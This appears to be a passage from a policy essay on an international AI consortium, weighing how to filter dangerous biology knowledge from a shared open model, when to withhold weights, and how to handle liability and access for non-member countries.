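The filtered model needs its own training run, because trying to remove knowledge from the finished frontier system would probably only hide it. A run using a tenth of the frontier system's compute would add 10% to the cost of the final training run. The members give outside testers three months with the model before publishing it. If the model's score rose from 15% to 25% when testers gave it a library of scientific papers, the members should restrict it to approved laboratories.

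Filtering out virology does not make a model worse at hacking. If the filtered model is better at hacking than every existing open model, the members should wait to publish it until software companies have fixed the serious flaws it can find. If a rival then publishes an equally capable hacking model, most of the reason for the delay disappears, but the biology limit still applies.

The frontier system fails by a wide margin, so its weights stay private no matter how many members want to share them. If a rival published a similar system, that would weaken the case for secrecy, but the members would do better to help defenders than to release another dangerous model. Theft of the weights would change the members' emergency plan more than their decision not to publish. Suspending the API can't stop a thief who has the weights, so the members would need to warn other governments and start emergency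 defenses. Officially publishing the stolen weights would only spread them to people who had not yet found a copy.

### Objections

**Members will disagree about what to filter.** One government may want to keep virology for its vaccine researchers, while another may want to remove criticism of its leaders. Letting each member exclude whatever it liked would remove a lot of harmless knowledge from the shared model, but requiring unanimous support for every exclusion would let a single member keep weapons research in the training data.

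Members could agree by a two-thirds vote on a short list of subjects that might help someone kill large numbers of people, and filter only those from the shared model. They could address everything else in their national versions. The AI Alliance already plans to let each partner apply its own values and policies to its own version without changing the base model.

Under that division of labor, a partner that fully owns its version could train dangerous knowledge back in and publish the result. Anyone else could try this with public weights, but a national laboratory would have better data and more compute than most attackers. Members should therefore have to put any version they publish through the same tests as the base model.

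**Shared ownership can make responsibility for harm unclear.** Suppose a Spanish clinic uses a Spanish version of a model trained in Canada and Japan, and the model's advice injures a patient. Each organization can blame another. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that spreading ownership and accountability across countries creates such problems.

A contract can make the consortium responsible for the shared model and its release tests, the national organization for its changes, and the clinic for how it used the result. Project Tapestry's record of changes could help investigators find the cause of a patient's injury. But the patient also needs someone to sue, and an international body may be immune from lawsuits, as Intelsat was. The founding treaty should create a legal entity that courts can hold liable and give it a compensation fund. A charge on API income could pay for the fund, but a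 project that only gave away weights would need contributions from its members.

**Outsiders get the weaker model**, and the AI Alliance itself argues that countries can't have meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance, because people will choose better foreign models. Tan and colleagues offer some evidence for this, reporting that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. But that figure measures popularity, and an unpopular model can still be a useful backup.

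The published model has to compete with other open models, or outsiders will download those instead and the consortium's safeguards will protect very few people. It could also do well at some things the leading models do badly, as Apertus tries to with languages that have fewer speakers. For work that needs the frontier system, the consortium could guarantee outsiders API access and let their governments nominate some of the vetted users.

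The consortium could also promise to reconsider every private model for publication at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, with testers from non-member countries taking part. It should not promise to publish every model eventually, because some may never be safe to publish.
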